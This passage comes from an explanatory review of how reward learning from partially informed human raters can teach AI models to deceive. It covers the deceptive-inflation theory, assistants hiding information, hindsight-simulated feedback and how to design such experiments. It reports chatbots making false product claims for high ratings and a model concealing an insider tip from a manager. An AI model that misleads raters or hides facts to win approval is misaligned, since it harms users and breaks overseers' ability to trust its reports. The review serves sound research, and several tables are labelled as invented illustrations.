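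The setting with a suspicion of 0.9 is also ambiguous, and the authors attribute the correction's success there to luck. When a log confirms only the drivers, this rater assigns a 10% chance to stopping and a 90% chance to a hidden failure, and so values the log at −4.4. The true values of 1 and −5 produce that average, but so do −3.5 and −4.5. If the learner had inferred the second pair, it would have rated stopping below an open attempt, which is worth −2.5, and would again have made the wasteful attempt. All ten runs ended in the right policy, so the luck presumably came from a bias in the learning procedure and not from how it shuffled the data.

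The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, provided that the rater's trust is above 0 and below 1. A silent log could still mean that the agent skipped NumPy or installed it quietly, but the learner can separate the two using other choices. It can work out the value of Python by comparing a visible NumPy failure with and without Python installed. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the rater's average. The corrected learner succeeds because rewards are added up state by state, which probably also caused the standard learner's mismatches. This method fails for CUDA because a completely empty log may also hide a failure, so the learner does not know the value of doing nothing.

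Ambiguity can lead to a worse policy, not just a missed improvement. In another of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit all the choices lead to worse policies than the one standard RLHF would select. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit, or combining cheap judgements from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view.

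### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

The corrected learner received the artificial rater's exact beliefs, but nobody could supply a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in the beliefs has to be depends on the example.

In the NumPy example with a trust of 0.1, the rater values a silent log 0.5 higher than a run known to have skipped NumPy. A learner that knows the true level of trust divides 0.5 by 0.1 and correctly infers that a quiet success is worth 5. If it assumes a trust of 0.2, it infers a value of 2.5. Quiet installation then appears to be worth 0.75 on average, against 1.5 for the verbose log, so the learner goes back to overjustification. Any assumed trust above 0.125 has this effect. When the real trust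 is 0.9, no error in the assumed trust would lead the learner away from the quiet installation. The correction is therefore most sensitive to such errors when the rater gives little weight to the event whose value the learner needs to find.

Lang and Forré propose modeling beliefs about features to reduce the need for exact knowledge. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. For example, if a rater always believes equally strongly that a program works and that it is secure, the rater's choices show only the combined value of these features. Changing what the rater sees can therefore also help to reveal what the rater values, for instance by including some programs that seem to work but not to be secure.

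Lang and Forré also prove that developers could replace the true model of the rater's beliefs with a more flexible one, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system, because its internal features may translate into the concepts people use. They support the idea with mathematical examples but no experiments.

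In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this kind require someone to list the rater's possible beliefs in advance, which does not work for open-ended tasks, where an agent can do or say almost anything. The objection applies to the correction as Lang and colleagues tested it, with a complete table of beliefs for a handful of logs. Li and colleagues instead use a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions. This avoids modelling the rater's beliefs, but only works if the record contains the facts the rater lacks and the monitor can recognise them.

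Wrong beliefs cause a similar problem when the learner is the one with the limited view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, before it can learn from that user's preferences. Part of their bound on the error in the learned rewards shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part caused by the system's faulty model of the world remains. They also run synthetic experiments that disturb the learner's beliefs, but these do not test what happens when a rater's view changes.

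### An assistant that can hide information

In other simulations, the assistant controls what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a model in which a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is. They ask when the assistant would withhold information, which they call observation interference.

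One of their examples resembles the CUDA case but ends differently. An assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no log. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person can run the experiment only when CUDA works and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant reveals its errors because its payoff depends on how the person's decision turns out, not on the person's approval.

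The same assistant may sometimes do better by hiding information. If it knows which versions of CUDA are compatible with the rest of the software but can't tell the person, it can remove the incompatible ones from the list. Hiding details can also help a person who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7 units, with equal probability, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A full manual stating the exact difference gives an average gain of about 3.86. A summary that says only which option is better gives about 3.93, because when the difference is small, the person is less likely to pick the wrong option with the summary than with the full manual.

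Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated choice among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide up to four products before the person chooses. The researchers estimated the average payoff in each condition from 30,000 trials.

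They first let the assistant see its quality for two products and varied how reliably the person chose the best-looking one. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant it made the choice itself. A random pick is worth 1 on average, and leaving only the product that looks most promising to the assistant raises this to about 1.21. A person who always picks the best visible quality gets about 1.33 without interference, so hiding four products would make that person worse off. With more reliable people, the assistant had to balance what it could convey by hiding products against what the person would lose.

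The effect of hiding products on the payoff also depended on how much private information the assistant had. With none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. As the assistant learned about more products, hiding more of them became worthwhile, up to a limit.

These simulations change what the person sees, but the person picks a product instead of rating the assistant's behaviour, and no reward model learns from the choice. They therefore do not test whether RLHF produces deceptive inflation. They do show that an agent can hide information and still serve the person well, so an experimenter who counts only how often an agent conceals something would wrongly treat such cases as failures.

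## How to design an experiment that changes what raters can see

Giving raters more information usually changes more than what they see. It can also make them more consistent or more wary, and either change can affect what a policy learns. A test of the theory has to separate these effects from the effect of seeing more.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant answers employees' questions from a company archive. Raters see its answers but not the archive. When the archive contains no answer, the assistant can say so or make one up, and raters can't tell a made-up answer from a real one.

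### Five ways to change the rater's view

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe how an ideal rater would use Bayes' rule to form a belief about what lies behind an observation. In compact form,

B(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) × Σ B(π) P^π(s), with the sum running over the policies π that the rater thinks possible.

P(o | s) is the probability that sequence s produces observation o. B(π) is the probability the rater initially gives to policy π, and P^π(s) is the probability that π produces s. Giving raters access to the archive changes P(o | s), because real and invented answers no longer look the same to them. Warning raters that the assistant sometimes cheats changes B(π) but not P(o | s). Real raters may not reason according to the formula, but it helps distinguish two interventions that are easy to confuse.

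| Change | What moves in the theory | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mask a field or a log | Observation function | A visible gap may make raters suspicious |
| Reveal the outcome before rating | Observation function | Raters may choose more consistently |
| Give raters time or tools to check | Observation function, if raters use them | Raters may also understand more and make fewer slips |
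| Give full access on a random share of episodes | Observation function, at random | Raters learn how often the policy cheats, which changes their belief |
| Tell raters something about the policy | Belief | Raters may become harsher about everything |

Revealing the outcome is the best-developed of these methods. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the table of product features the chatbots were reading from. Language models played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. In one condition they rated the advice straight after the conversation. In the others they first learned either some of how the purchase turned out ("partial hindsight") or all of it ("oracle hindsight"). Two levels of disclosure are useful, but the theory does not predict that partial hindsight must give an intermediate result, since showing raters only failures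 can make a policy worse.

In that method the outcome is simulated, so the rater may see something that would not have happened. Liang and colleagues argue that this does little harm as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation, because its mistakes are then independent of what the chatbot said and the chatbot cannot get a better rating by encouraging them. In Lang and colleagues' terms, showing the rater a real outcome changes the observation function, while showing a simulated one replaces the rater's guess about the future with one that the policy cannot influence.

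Sometimes the policy's behaviour determines whether the rater learns the outcome. When Liang and colleagues tested their chatbots on people, buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, but people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly told someone that nothing suitable was in stock, that person would not have discovered the error. Experimenters should therefore list the outcomes that raters still cannot tell apart after the disclosure.

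Experiments that give raters extra time or checking tools are harder to interpret. If raters never open the log, they see nothing new, so the experimenter needs to record what they open. Opening it may also lead them to read the answer itself more carefully, so a difference between groups could come from the new evidence, better understanding or fewer careless mistakes.

Giving raters full access on a random share of episodes amounts to auditing those episodes. Suppose raters value a real answer at 10, an admission that the archive has none at 2, and an invented answer at −6. If they think an unchecked answer has a 90% chance of being real, they estimate its value at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 8.4. They will almost always prefer an invented answer to an admission when they can't check it, and the admission when they can. In direct comparisons between the two, they will therefore choose the invented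 answer more often until audits cover about half of the episodes. If the learner averaged numerical scores instead, the admission would start to score higher once audits covered 44% of episodes. An audit rate of 10% would leave the incentive to invent in place, unless the audits also made raters less trusting of the answers they could not check.

Raters who are warned that an assistant cheats may mark down even an honest admission, in which case the warning has changed their values as well as their beliefs. To test for this, the experimenter can have warned and unwarned raters score answers with the archive in view. If the warning changed only beliefs, the two groups' scores should agree, because the archive leaves nothing to be suspicious about. This check is particularly useful when the rater is a language model, which may treat an instruction to be suspicious as an instruction to be strict.

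### What has to stay the same

The groups should have the same tasks, starting policy, training method, number of training steps and number of labels, and their raters should be equally able. Replacing a weak rater who sees little with a strong one who sees everything would change both the rater's ability and what the rater can see.

The policy must also have the same information in every condition. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot saw the full table of features no matter what the rater saw. If the chatbot had lost access along with the rater, a false claim about a television's resolution might have been an honest guess.

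Information given to the evaluator can also leak to the policy. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. They kept the agent, its tools and the task fixed, and changed only what the evaluator used to accept or reject each edit. One evaluator relied on the agent's claim, another was a stronger model that read the files, and a third checked the number of sign-ups. They didn't train the agent on the feedback, but several of their precautions would suit a training experiment.

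They put the sign-up count on a separate network so that the agent couldn't read it. At the start of every run they checked that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored beside the count, and after every edit they searched its output for that string. They also noticed that the evaluator with access to sign-ups was passing the numbers back to the agent, which might have helped it plan. They ran a variant of the experiment in which the agent learned only whether its edit had been accepted. The website ended with an average of 110 sign-ups in this variant and 113 in the original. With three runs of each, seeing the sign-up numbers may have helped the agent a little, but it does not seem to have been the main cause of the improvement.

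Experimenters also have to choose whether raters judge a fixed set of answers or new ones generated as the policy changes. With a fixed set, both groups of raters judge identical pairs, so any difference between the trained policies must come from the labels. But if the set contains no invented claims, training can't reward them. New answers let the policy discover new ways of looking good, but the two groups soon rate different material. Liang and colleagues used training methods of both kinds.

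### The problem of label noise

Better-informed raters tend to make fewer random mistakes. A reward model trained on their choices will be more accurate, and the resulting policy will probably be more useful, whether or not raters were being misled before. A general improvement after raters are shown outcomes therefore doesn't confirm the theory.

One remedy is to make the informed raters' labels as noisy as the uninformed raters' labels. Suppose that, when nothing relevant to a pair of answers is hidden, raters without the archive choose the better answer 80% of the time and raters with it do so 90% of the time. Flipping a random 12.5% of the informed raters' choices lowers their accuracy to 80%. If p is the original chance that a rater prefers one answer and f is the share of choices flipped, the new chance is f + (1 − 2f)p. When f is below one half, this is above 50% exactly when p is,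 so flipping weakens a preference but cannot reverse it. A hidden fact, by contrast, can make raters systematically prefer the worse answer. If policies trained without outcomes still invent more answers than policies trained on the noisier informed labels, noise does not explain the difference.

The experimenter can also collect ten times as many labels from raters without the archive. Their random errors would then matter less, but according to the theory the incentive to invent answers would remain.

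### Hiding a single attribute

A sharper test would hide only one attribute of the policy's work. Researchers could adapt the shopping task for this, since each product has eight features and the descriptions can make any of them good, bad or unspecified. Suppose one group of raters can check a television's refresh rate but not its resolution, and the reverse is true for another group. The following results are invented.

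| Training condition | False favourable claims about resolution | False favourable claims about refresh rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution hidden from raters | 40% | 12% |
| Refresh rate hidden from raters | 10% | 36% |

In each condition, the chatbot makes more false claims about the feature raters could not check, by 28 percentage points in one condition and 26 in the other. Noisier labels would have made the chatbot worse on both features, and if one feature were harder, the chatbot would have made more false claims about it in both conditions. Some false claims about the visible feature would be consistent with the theory, as long as the increase is concentrated in claims about the hidden feature.

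Raters in each condition also need the same amount to read. The experimenter can replace the missing feature with irrelevant text of equal length, such as warehouse codes. If a policy trained with the codes becomes as truthful as one trained with the real feature, the raters' attention or effort is a more likely explanation than the information in the feature. The codes also fill a gap on the page that might make raters suspicious.

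Experimenters should count both flattering and unflattering false claims. A chatbot that misreads its table will sometimes call a good feature bad, but raters don't reward that mistake. Shkolnikov (2026) similarly argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a model's preference for a false answer is evidence of deception only if the falsehood brings it some advantage. In this experiment, inflation should produce more flattering errors than unflattering ones.

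### Estimating the returns and the errors

Nobody can write down the full list of possible histories for a language model, but an experimenter can estimate the theory's four quantities from ratings:

1. Give every trained policy the same test questions and draw several answers to each with the same sampling settings.
2. Have new raters score each answer under the restricted view. The average score for one answer estimates G_obs, and the average over all answers estimates J_obs.
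3. Have other raters from the same pool score the answers after they have seen and understood the outcome. These averages estimate G and J.
4. Subtract G from G_obs for each answer. Average the positive differences to get E+ and the sizes of the negative ones to get E-, counting every other answer as zero.

The difference between the raters' score and the true score has to be calculated for each answer before averaging. If raters overrate one of two answers by 2 and underrate the other by 2, J_obs equals J, although E+ and E- are both 1. The reward model's score can't replace J_obs, because a policy may have found answers that the reward model scores highly but no rater would. Those high scores come from a flaw in the reward model, not from a rater's false belief.

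Language models choose their words partly at random, so a difference in sampling settings between two groups could look like a difference in honesty. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, two models read a log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Even when a model favoured the true answer, it sometimes gave the false one. The settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 situations for Google's Gemma 4 and 31 of 480 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and in those situations it appeared in about one sample in five.

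Ratings and true values also need a common zero. Comparisons determine values only up to a constant, but adding one point to every rating changes both errors. Liang and colleagues set a shopper's true utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. They converted star ratings to the same range, from −1 to 1, but matching the ranges doesn't guarantee that the numbers mean the same thing. A shopper might give four stars, or 0.5, to a chatbot that truthfully says nothing in stock is suitable. The utility of that visit is 0, so the calculation would show an overestimate of 0.5 even though the shopper believes nothing false.

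Using one rating scale for both views avoids this problem. In their human study, Liang and colleagues had participants rate the same conversation before and after learning the outcome. Some people may stick to their first score to stay consistent, so it would help to have other participants rate only after learning the outcome.

Random variation between raters causes a less obvious bias, because every chance difference between the views counts towards either E+ or E-. Suppose raters are right on average, but individual scores vary with a standard deviation of one point under each view. With one rater per view, the four steps would still give an E+ and an E- of about 0.56 each. Sixteen raters per view would reduce this to about 0.14. The experimenter can also use half of the raters to decide whether an answer was overrated or underrated and the other half to measure by how much. Where there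 is no real error, the measured amounts then average zero.

If raters only accept or reject, the experimenter can measure how often they accept work that did not help and how often they accept work that did, the two rates Park and Choi reported. These rates describe the raters and don't depend on how often the policy does bad work, whereas E+ combines how badly raters misjudge a deceptive answer with how often the policy gives one. Reporting E+ alongside the two rates lets readers tell whether the policy learned to exploit an existing weakness in the raters more often or found a new one.

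The true value should come from a source other than the feedback being tested. Park and Choi defined an error as accepting an edit that did not raise sign-ups. One of their evaluators accepted only edits that did, so its error rate was zero by definition, as they pointed out.

The experimenter can measure raters' beliefs by asking them how likely it is that the archive contained a given answer. The question might make raters suspicious, so it should go to raters who do not supply training labels.

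### Replacing the unknown best policy

Nobody knows the best policy for a realistic language task, so experimenters need another reference. Lang and colleagues loosely describe the reference policy as the one that would have resulted without some intervention, which in their case is the introduction of partial observability. A practical substitute is therefore a policy trained in the same way on feedback from fully informed raters.

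The experimenter should score the informed policy under the restricted view as well as the full one. Otherwise its J_obs would come from raters who saw more than the other policy's raters did. The comparison would then reflect a difference in views as well as in policies, and the lemma about pairs of policies would not apply.

The informed policy may still be much worse than the best possible policy, for example because training ended too early. To check this, the experimenter can sample many answers to each question from the starting model and keep the one with the highest true value. If these answers are much better than the informed policy's, the informed policy is a weak reference, so the measured loss of true return is probably too small.

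### What the policy believes the rater can see

A language model may behave differently because its prompt mentions what the reader knows, even before any training on feedback. Shkolnikov tested this with a fictional trading agent that had used inside information and then had to report to a manager. The prompt stated either that the manager already knew about the tip or that she knew only what the report would tell her. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

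Those averages combine results that differed greatly with the wording of the questions. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on the exact description of the manager's knowledge was inconclusive. The evidence shows that a model can respond to a description of its reader, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in general.

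The theory concerns what raters actually see, not how the prompt describes it, so a clean experiment uses the same description of raters in every group's prompts, or none at all. After training, the experimenter can tell each policy whether its reader will see the archive. If a policy trained without outcomes stops inventing answers when told that the reader can check them, it has learned to take into account what the reader can see. If it keeps inventing them, it has learned a more general habit. Both results are compatible with deceptive inflation, but they call for different remedies.

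### An invented experiment with four cells

The following design and all its numbers are invented. It uses the archive assistant again and varies whether raters see what the archive contains and whether they are trusting or suspicious. The archive contains the answer to half of the questions. As before, raters value a real answer at 10, an admission at 2 and an invention at −6. The assistant can also document a real answer with a long account of its search. The account proves that the answer is real but wastes the reader's time, so the result is worth only 7. The assistant cannot document an invented answer.

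Trusting raters think a brief answer has a 90% chance of being real, which makes it worth 8.4 to them. Suspicious raters put the chance at 40%, which makes it worth 0.4. The assistant has four possible policies.

| If the archive has the answer | If it does not | J | J_obs, trusting raters | J_obs, suspicious raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | Admit it | 6 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Answer briefly | Invent one | 2 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
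| Document the answer | Admit it | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Document the answer | Invent one | 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 |

If raters see the archive, their estimates equal the true values, and training selects brief answers with honest admissions. If they can't see it, training selects whichever policy has the highest J_obs for that type of rater. To make the four cells comparable, raters who cannot see the archive and have the same level of trust as the raters used in training score all the final policies.

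| Training condition | Predicted policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E- | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden, trusting | Answer briefly or invent | 2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 0.8 | Deceptive inflation |
| Outcome hidden, suspicious | Document or admit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | Overjustification |
| Outcome shown, trusting | Answer briefly or admit | 6 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.8 | None (reference) |
| Outcome shown, suspicious | Answer briefly or admit | 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 | None (reference) |

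The theory therefore predicts that trust matters only when the outcome is hidden. Showing the outcome should raise the true return by 4 with trusting raters and by 1.5 with suspicious ones, and should stop both inventions and needless documentation. Label noise alone would not be expected to concentrate inventions in one cell and needless documentation in another. Real policies will mix these behaviours, so the prediction is about how often each occurs.

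An experiment meant to stop inventions by lowering raters' trust has to lower it far enough. A rater who thinks a brief answer has probability t of being real values it at 16t − 6. Inventing beats admitting when t is above 0.5, and documenting a real answer beats giving it briefly when t is below about 0.81. Between these values, training should select the policy that documents real answers and invents the rest, which shows both failures and has a true return of only 0.5. A warning that lowered trust from 90% to 70% would thus produce the worst policy of all. An experimenter who expected suspicion to stop the inventions might take this as evidence against the theory, but the theory predicts it at that level of trust.

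It would count against the theory if the assistant invented answers to 40% of the unanswerable questions in all four cells, even though the raters who saw the archive had noticed the inventions and marked them down. Hidden outcomes could then not be the main cause of the inventions. It would also be damaging if, with the outcome hidden, the assistant invented more answers when trained on suspicious raters' judgements than on trusting raters', even though the suspicious raters' measured trust was well below 50%. And if trusting raters preferred inventions to admissions, and the assistant tried inventing during training but did not learn the habit, that would suggest that RLHF does not maximise J_obs as the theory assumes.

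Each cell needs several training runs. Testing one trained policy on thousands of questions can show precisely how that policy behaves, but not whether another run under the same conditions would have turned out the same way. Park and Choi repeated each condition three times and advised reading the resulting intervals as observed ranges.

### A checklist for judging studies

- Did the researchers change what raters saw, what raters believed, or both?
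- Did the policy have the same information in every group, including what it was told about its raters?
- Were the number of labels, the ability of the raters and the amount of training equal?
- Did the researchers rule out label noise, for example by matching it between groups?
- Did flattering errors increase mainly on the attribute that raters could not check?
- Did they measure true value separately from the training feedback and on the same scale as the ratings?
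- Which reference policy did they use, and did they score it under the restricted view too?
- Did they measure what raters believed about ambiguous results?
- How many separate training runs support the result, and what result would have counted against the theory?

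## Training experiments that show raters the outcome first

The experiments by Liang and colleagues with shopping chatbots are the closest direct test of the theory on language models. Only what raters can see changes between conditions. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters learn an outcome before they judge. They presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and the version they published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026 covers three tasks.

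### Three tasks with a hidden table

In the shopping task, a customer chooses between three products or buys nothing. The chatbot reads a table that gives each product's price and eight features. For a television, these include resolution, refresh rate and whether it can play 3D films. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. Every customer has a feature they insist on, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price.

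The other two tasks follow the same pattern. In one, a chatbot recommends restaurants, and the customer can't see features such as the freshness of the pasta or the quality of the wine list. In the other, it recommends online courses, and the hidden features include the instructor's background and whether the course leads to a certificate. Each type of product has eight features with three possible descriptions each, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible profiles. Because the researchers write the table of features, they can check every claim against it and calculate true utility without relying on a rater.

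A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It questioned the chatbot, reasoned about the choice in writing, and then picked whichever of the four options (A, B, C or nothing) it gave the highest probability. It did this at two stores and then chose the store whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues used these store preferences as training labels. They collected 11,000 labels for each of two chatbots that are small by present standards, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and held out 1,000 for validation.

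With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the stores knowing only what the chatbots had told it. With partial hindsight, it also learned some of the outcome, such as whether the product it had bought had the required feature, but not the details of all the other products. With full hindsight, it saw all the outcome information.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model and lets the chatbot produce new answers as it learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The table gives the results for the shopping task. Ratings and utilities are on a scale from −1 to 1, and the last column is the rating minus the utility.

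| Method | Feedback in training | Rating | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they had insisted on. Most of them still gave the chatbot five stars.

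During training on immediate feedback, ratings rose steadily while utility fell. Label noise does not easily explain this, because it would have slowed the chatbot's improvement but not pushed it steadily towards bad advice. During training on hindsight feedback, utility rose and became positive.

If ratings and utilities share a scale, these averages establish deceptive inflation. The gap equals E+ − E-, so the overestimation error of the PPO chatbot trained on immediate feedback is at least 1.68. For the PPO chatbot trained with full hindsight, E+ − E- is only 0.07. No rating can be wrong by more than 2, and a rating can't be too high and too low at once, so E+ and E- add up to at most 2, and this chatbot's overestimation error is at most about 1.04. With the hindsight-trained chatbot as the reference, immediate feedback produced both more overestimation and a higher rating, as Definition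 4.3 requires. The same calculation works for partial hindsight and for DPO. The averages are not enough to show whether the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also exhibits overjustification, because they don't determine how much customers underestimated the hindsight-trained one.

These results call for caution because star ratings do not match utility for satisfied customers who rightly buy nothing. The definition of the satisfaction rating also does not specify whether customers of the hindsight-trained chatbots gave it before or after they learned the outcome. If they gave it afterwards, part of the drop from 0.97 to 0.41 comes from the change in what customers had seen when they gave the rating, and the comparison no longer satisfies the definition.

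PPO did more damage than DPO when feedback was immediate. Liang and colleagues found that utility was 0.20 lower under PPO, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00011). This may be because PPO can try answers outside the original comparisons, which could make it better at finding ones that customers like, but the methods differ in other ways that could also explain the result. Partial hindsight closed most of the gap under both methods, and under SimPO, which, like DPO, learns from fixed comparisons.

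Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern with immediate feedback and partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight also outperformed ordinary RLHF in the restaurant and course tasks.

### Hidden prices and an omitted dishwasher

Liang and colleagues also varied whether customers could see prices, to find out how a more restricted view affects feedback and behaviour. They do not report separate results for the two settings. Separate results would have tested whether false claims concentrate on what raters cannot check. If the theory is right, a chatbot trained with visible prices should have little to gain from misquoting them, though it might still misdescribe the screen.

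One published conversation shows that a chatbot can still tell the truth about facts hidden from the customer. The customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution and could see neither prices nor features. Options A and C had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but the table did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback quoted all three prices correctly but claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended C.

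In another conversation with the hindsight-trained chatbot, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only A qualified. The customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, when buying B would have given a utility of 1. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, because the customer never learns about the products they didn't buy and so cannot punish the chatbot for leaving out B.

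That explains why training might not correct the omission, but not why it would reward it. Mentioning B would have saved the customer $180, and the customer would presumably have been at least as pleased to learn that B had the right racks. The chatbot may simply have misread the table. If omissions like this were common under partial hindsight and rare under full hindsight, they would support the theory's claim that errors persist where raters still can't see them. The difference in average utility between the two conditions, 0.06 under PPO and 0.05 under DPO, is in that direction but small.

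### Hidden facts or bad predictions?

Liang and colleagues call their problem "distinct" from partial observability and do not present their work as a test of the theory by Lang and colleagues. In their account, the customer has trouble predicting the consequences of a decision, and the chatbot does harm by shaping that prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that partial observability could not be the main issue because partial hindsight worked almost as well as full hindsight.

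This argument is weak. Whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the conversation takes place, and the customer mispredicts the outcome because only the chatbot can read that fact in the table. Both forms of hindsight reveal whether the purchased product meets the customer's main requirement, so their similar results show only that the remaining hidden facts mattered less, not that hidden facts were unimportant.

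The shopping task also fits the formal theory if the sequence of states includes the customer's purchase and what the product turns out to be. Immediate feedback then corresponds to an observation function that leaves out the end of the sequence, and hindsight feedback to one that includes it. Liang and colleagues add a model of the harm, in which the customer acts on a false belief, so the lie changes what happens as well as how the customer rates it.

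The two accounts differ more clearly on tasks where the outcome depends on future events, such as giving investment advice. A rater could see everything the chatbot sees and still predict the outcome badly. None of the three tasks tests that case.

### Tests with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people recruited online test two of the finished chatbots. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on feedback given with partial hindsight. The simulated customer gave the feedback used in training, so the study shows whether the resulting behaviour misleads people but not what a chatbot would learn from people's own ratings.

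The researchers drew 10 shopping scenarios from their test set and assigned 20 participants to each, 10 per chatbot. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided what to buy. They rated the service from one to five stars before and after the buyers learned the outcome. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
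|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On this single scale, people overrated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback by a net average of 1.09 stars, while their two ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were almost identical. People's first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with the utility they later got. For the other chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation (p = 0.47), so a good rating was little evidence that the customer had bought the right thing.

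These figures show that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave worse advice and that people did not notice. This only partly matches deceptive inflation, which also requires a higher apparent return. The first ratings differ by 0.05 stars, and with about 100 people per chatbot, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.14 stars, so there is no good evidence that people liked this chatbot more.

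The simulated customers seemed to like it more. They gave the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with DPO a rating of 0.95 after immediate feedback, against 0.35 after partial hindsight. On the same scale, people's first ratings of the Llama-3-8B chatbots come to about 0.37 and 0.35. The comparison is rough because the chatbots are different, but the simulated customers may have been easier to impress than people are. If so, people's ratings would have rewarded false claims less strongly.

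Liang and colleagues separately compared the simulated customer's choices with those of people. They had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios from the training data and counted the majority's preferred store as the human choice. The simulated customer agreed with the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. The ten matches are encouraging but give an imprecise estimate, since they would still occur about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were 74%. Majority voting also removes the disagreements between individuals that a real set of training labels would contain.

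The small number of scenarios also limits the main human study. Participants in the same scenario who dealt with the same chatbot read answers from the same prepared set, so adding participants gives a more precise measure of how customers react to those answers but no new information about how the chatbot behaves elsewhere. In the study, hindsight reduced the rate of hallucination, meaning false claims about the products, from 80% to 0%. This is a large effect, but it was measured on only 10 scenarios. The very small p-values (4 × 10^−8 for the difference in utility) likewise apply only to these two trained chatbots.

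### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome, because waiting for real outcomes is slow and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice may be unethical. They state formally why the chatbot can't exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the utility the customer can expect if the world is really in state s. The two kinds of feedback estimate different averages:

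- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s is drawn from b(s | z), the customer's own belief after the conversation.
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s is drawn from P_W(s), the belief of a simulator that has not seen the conversation.

Because z appears twice in the foresight value, the chatbot can raise that value either by helping the customer choose well or by making the customer believe the world is better than it is. The hindsight value depends on z only through what the customer does, so the chatbot has to give good advice to raise it.

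An example with invented numbers shows how the method can work even when the simulated outcome is sometimes wrong. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that it does. The customer therefore values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating than an honest answer would. If the customer instead sees a simulated outcome before rating, and the simulation is correct 80% of the time, the lie's average rating falls to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, below the 0 for an honest answer. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the customer's confidence from 90% to 99%, but it couldn't change the simulator's accuracy.

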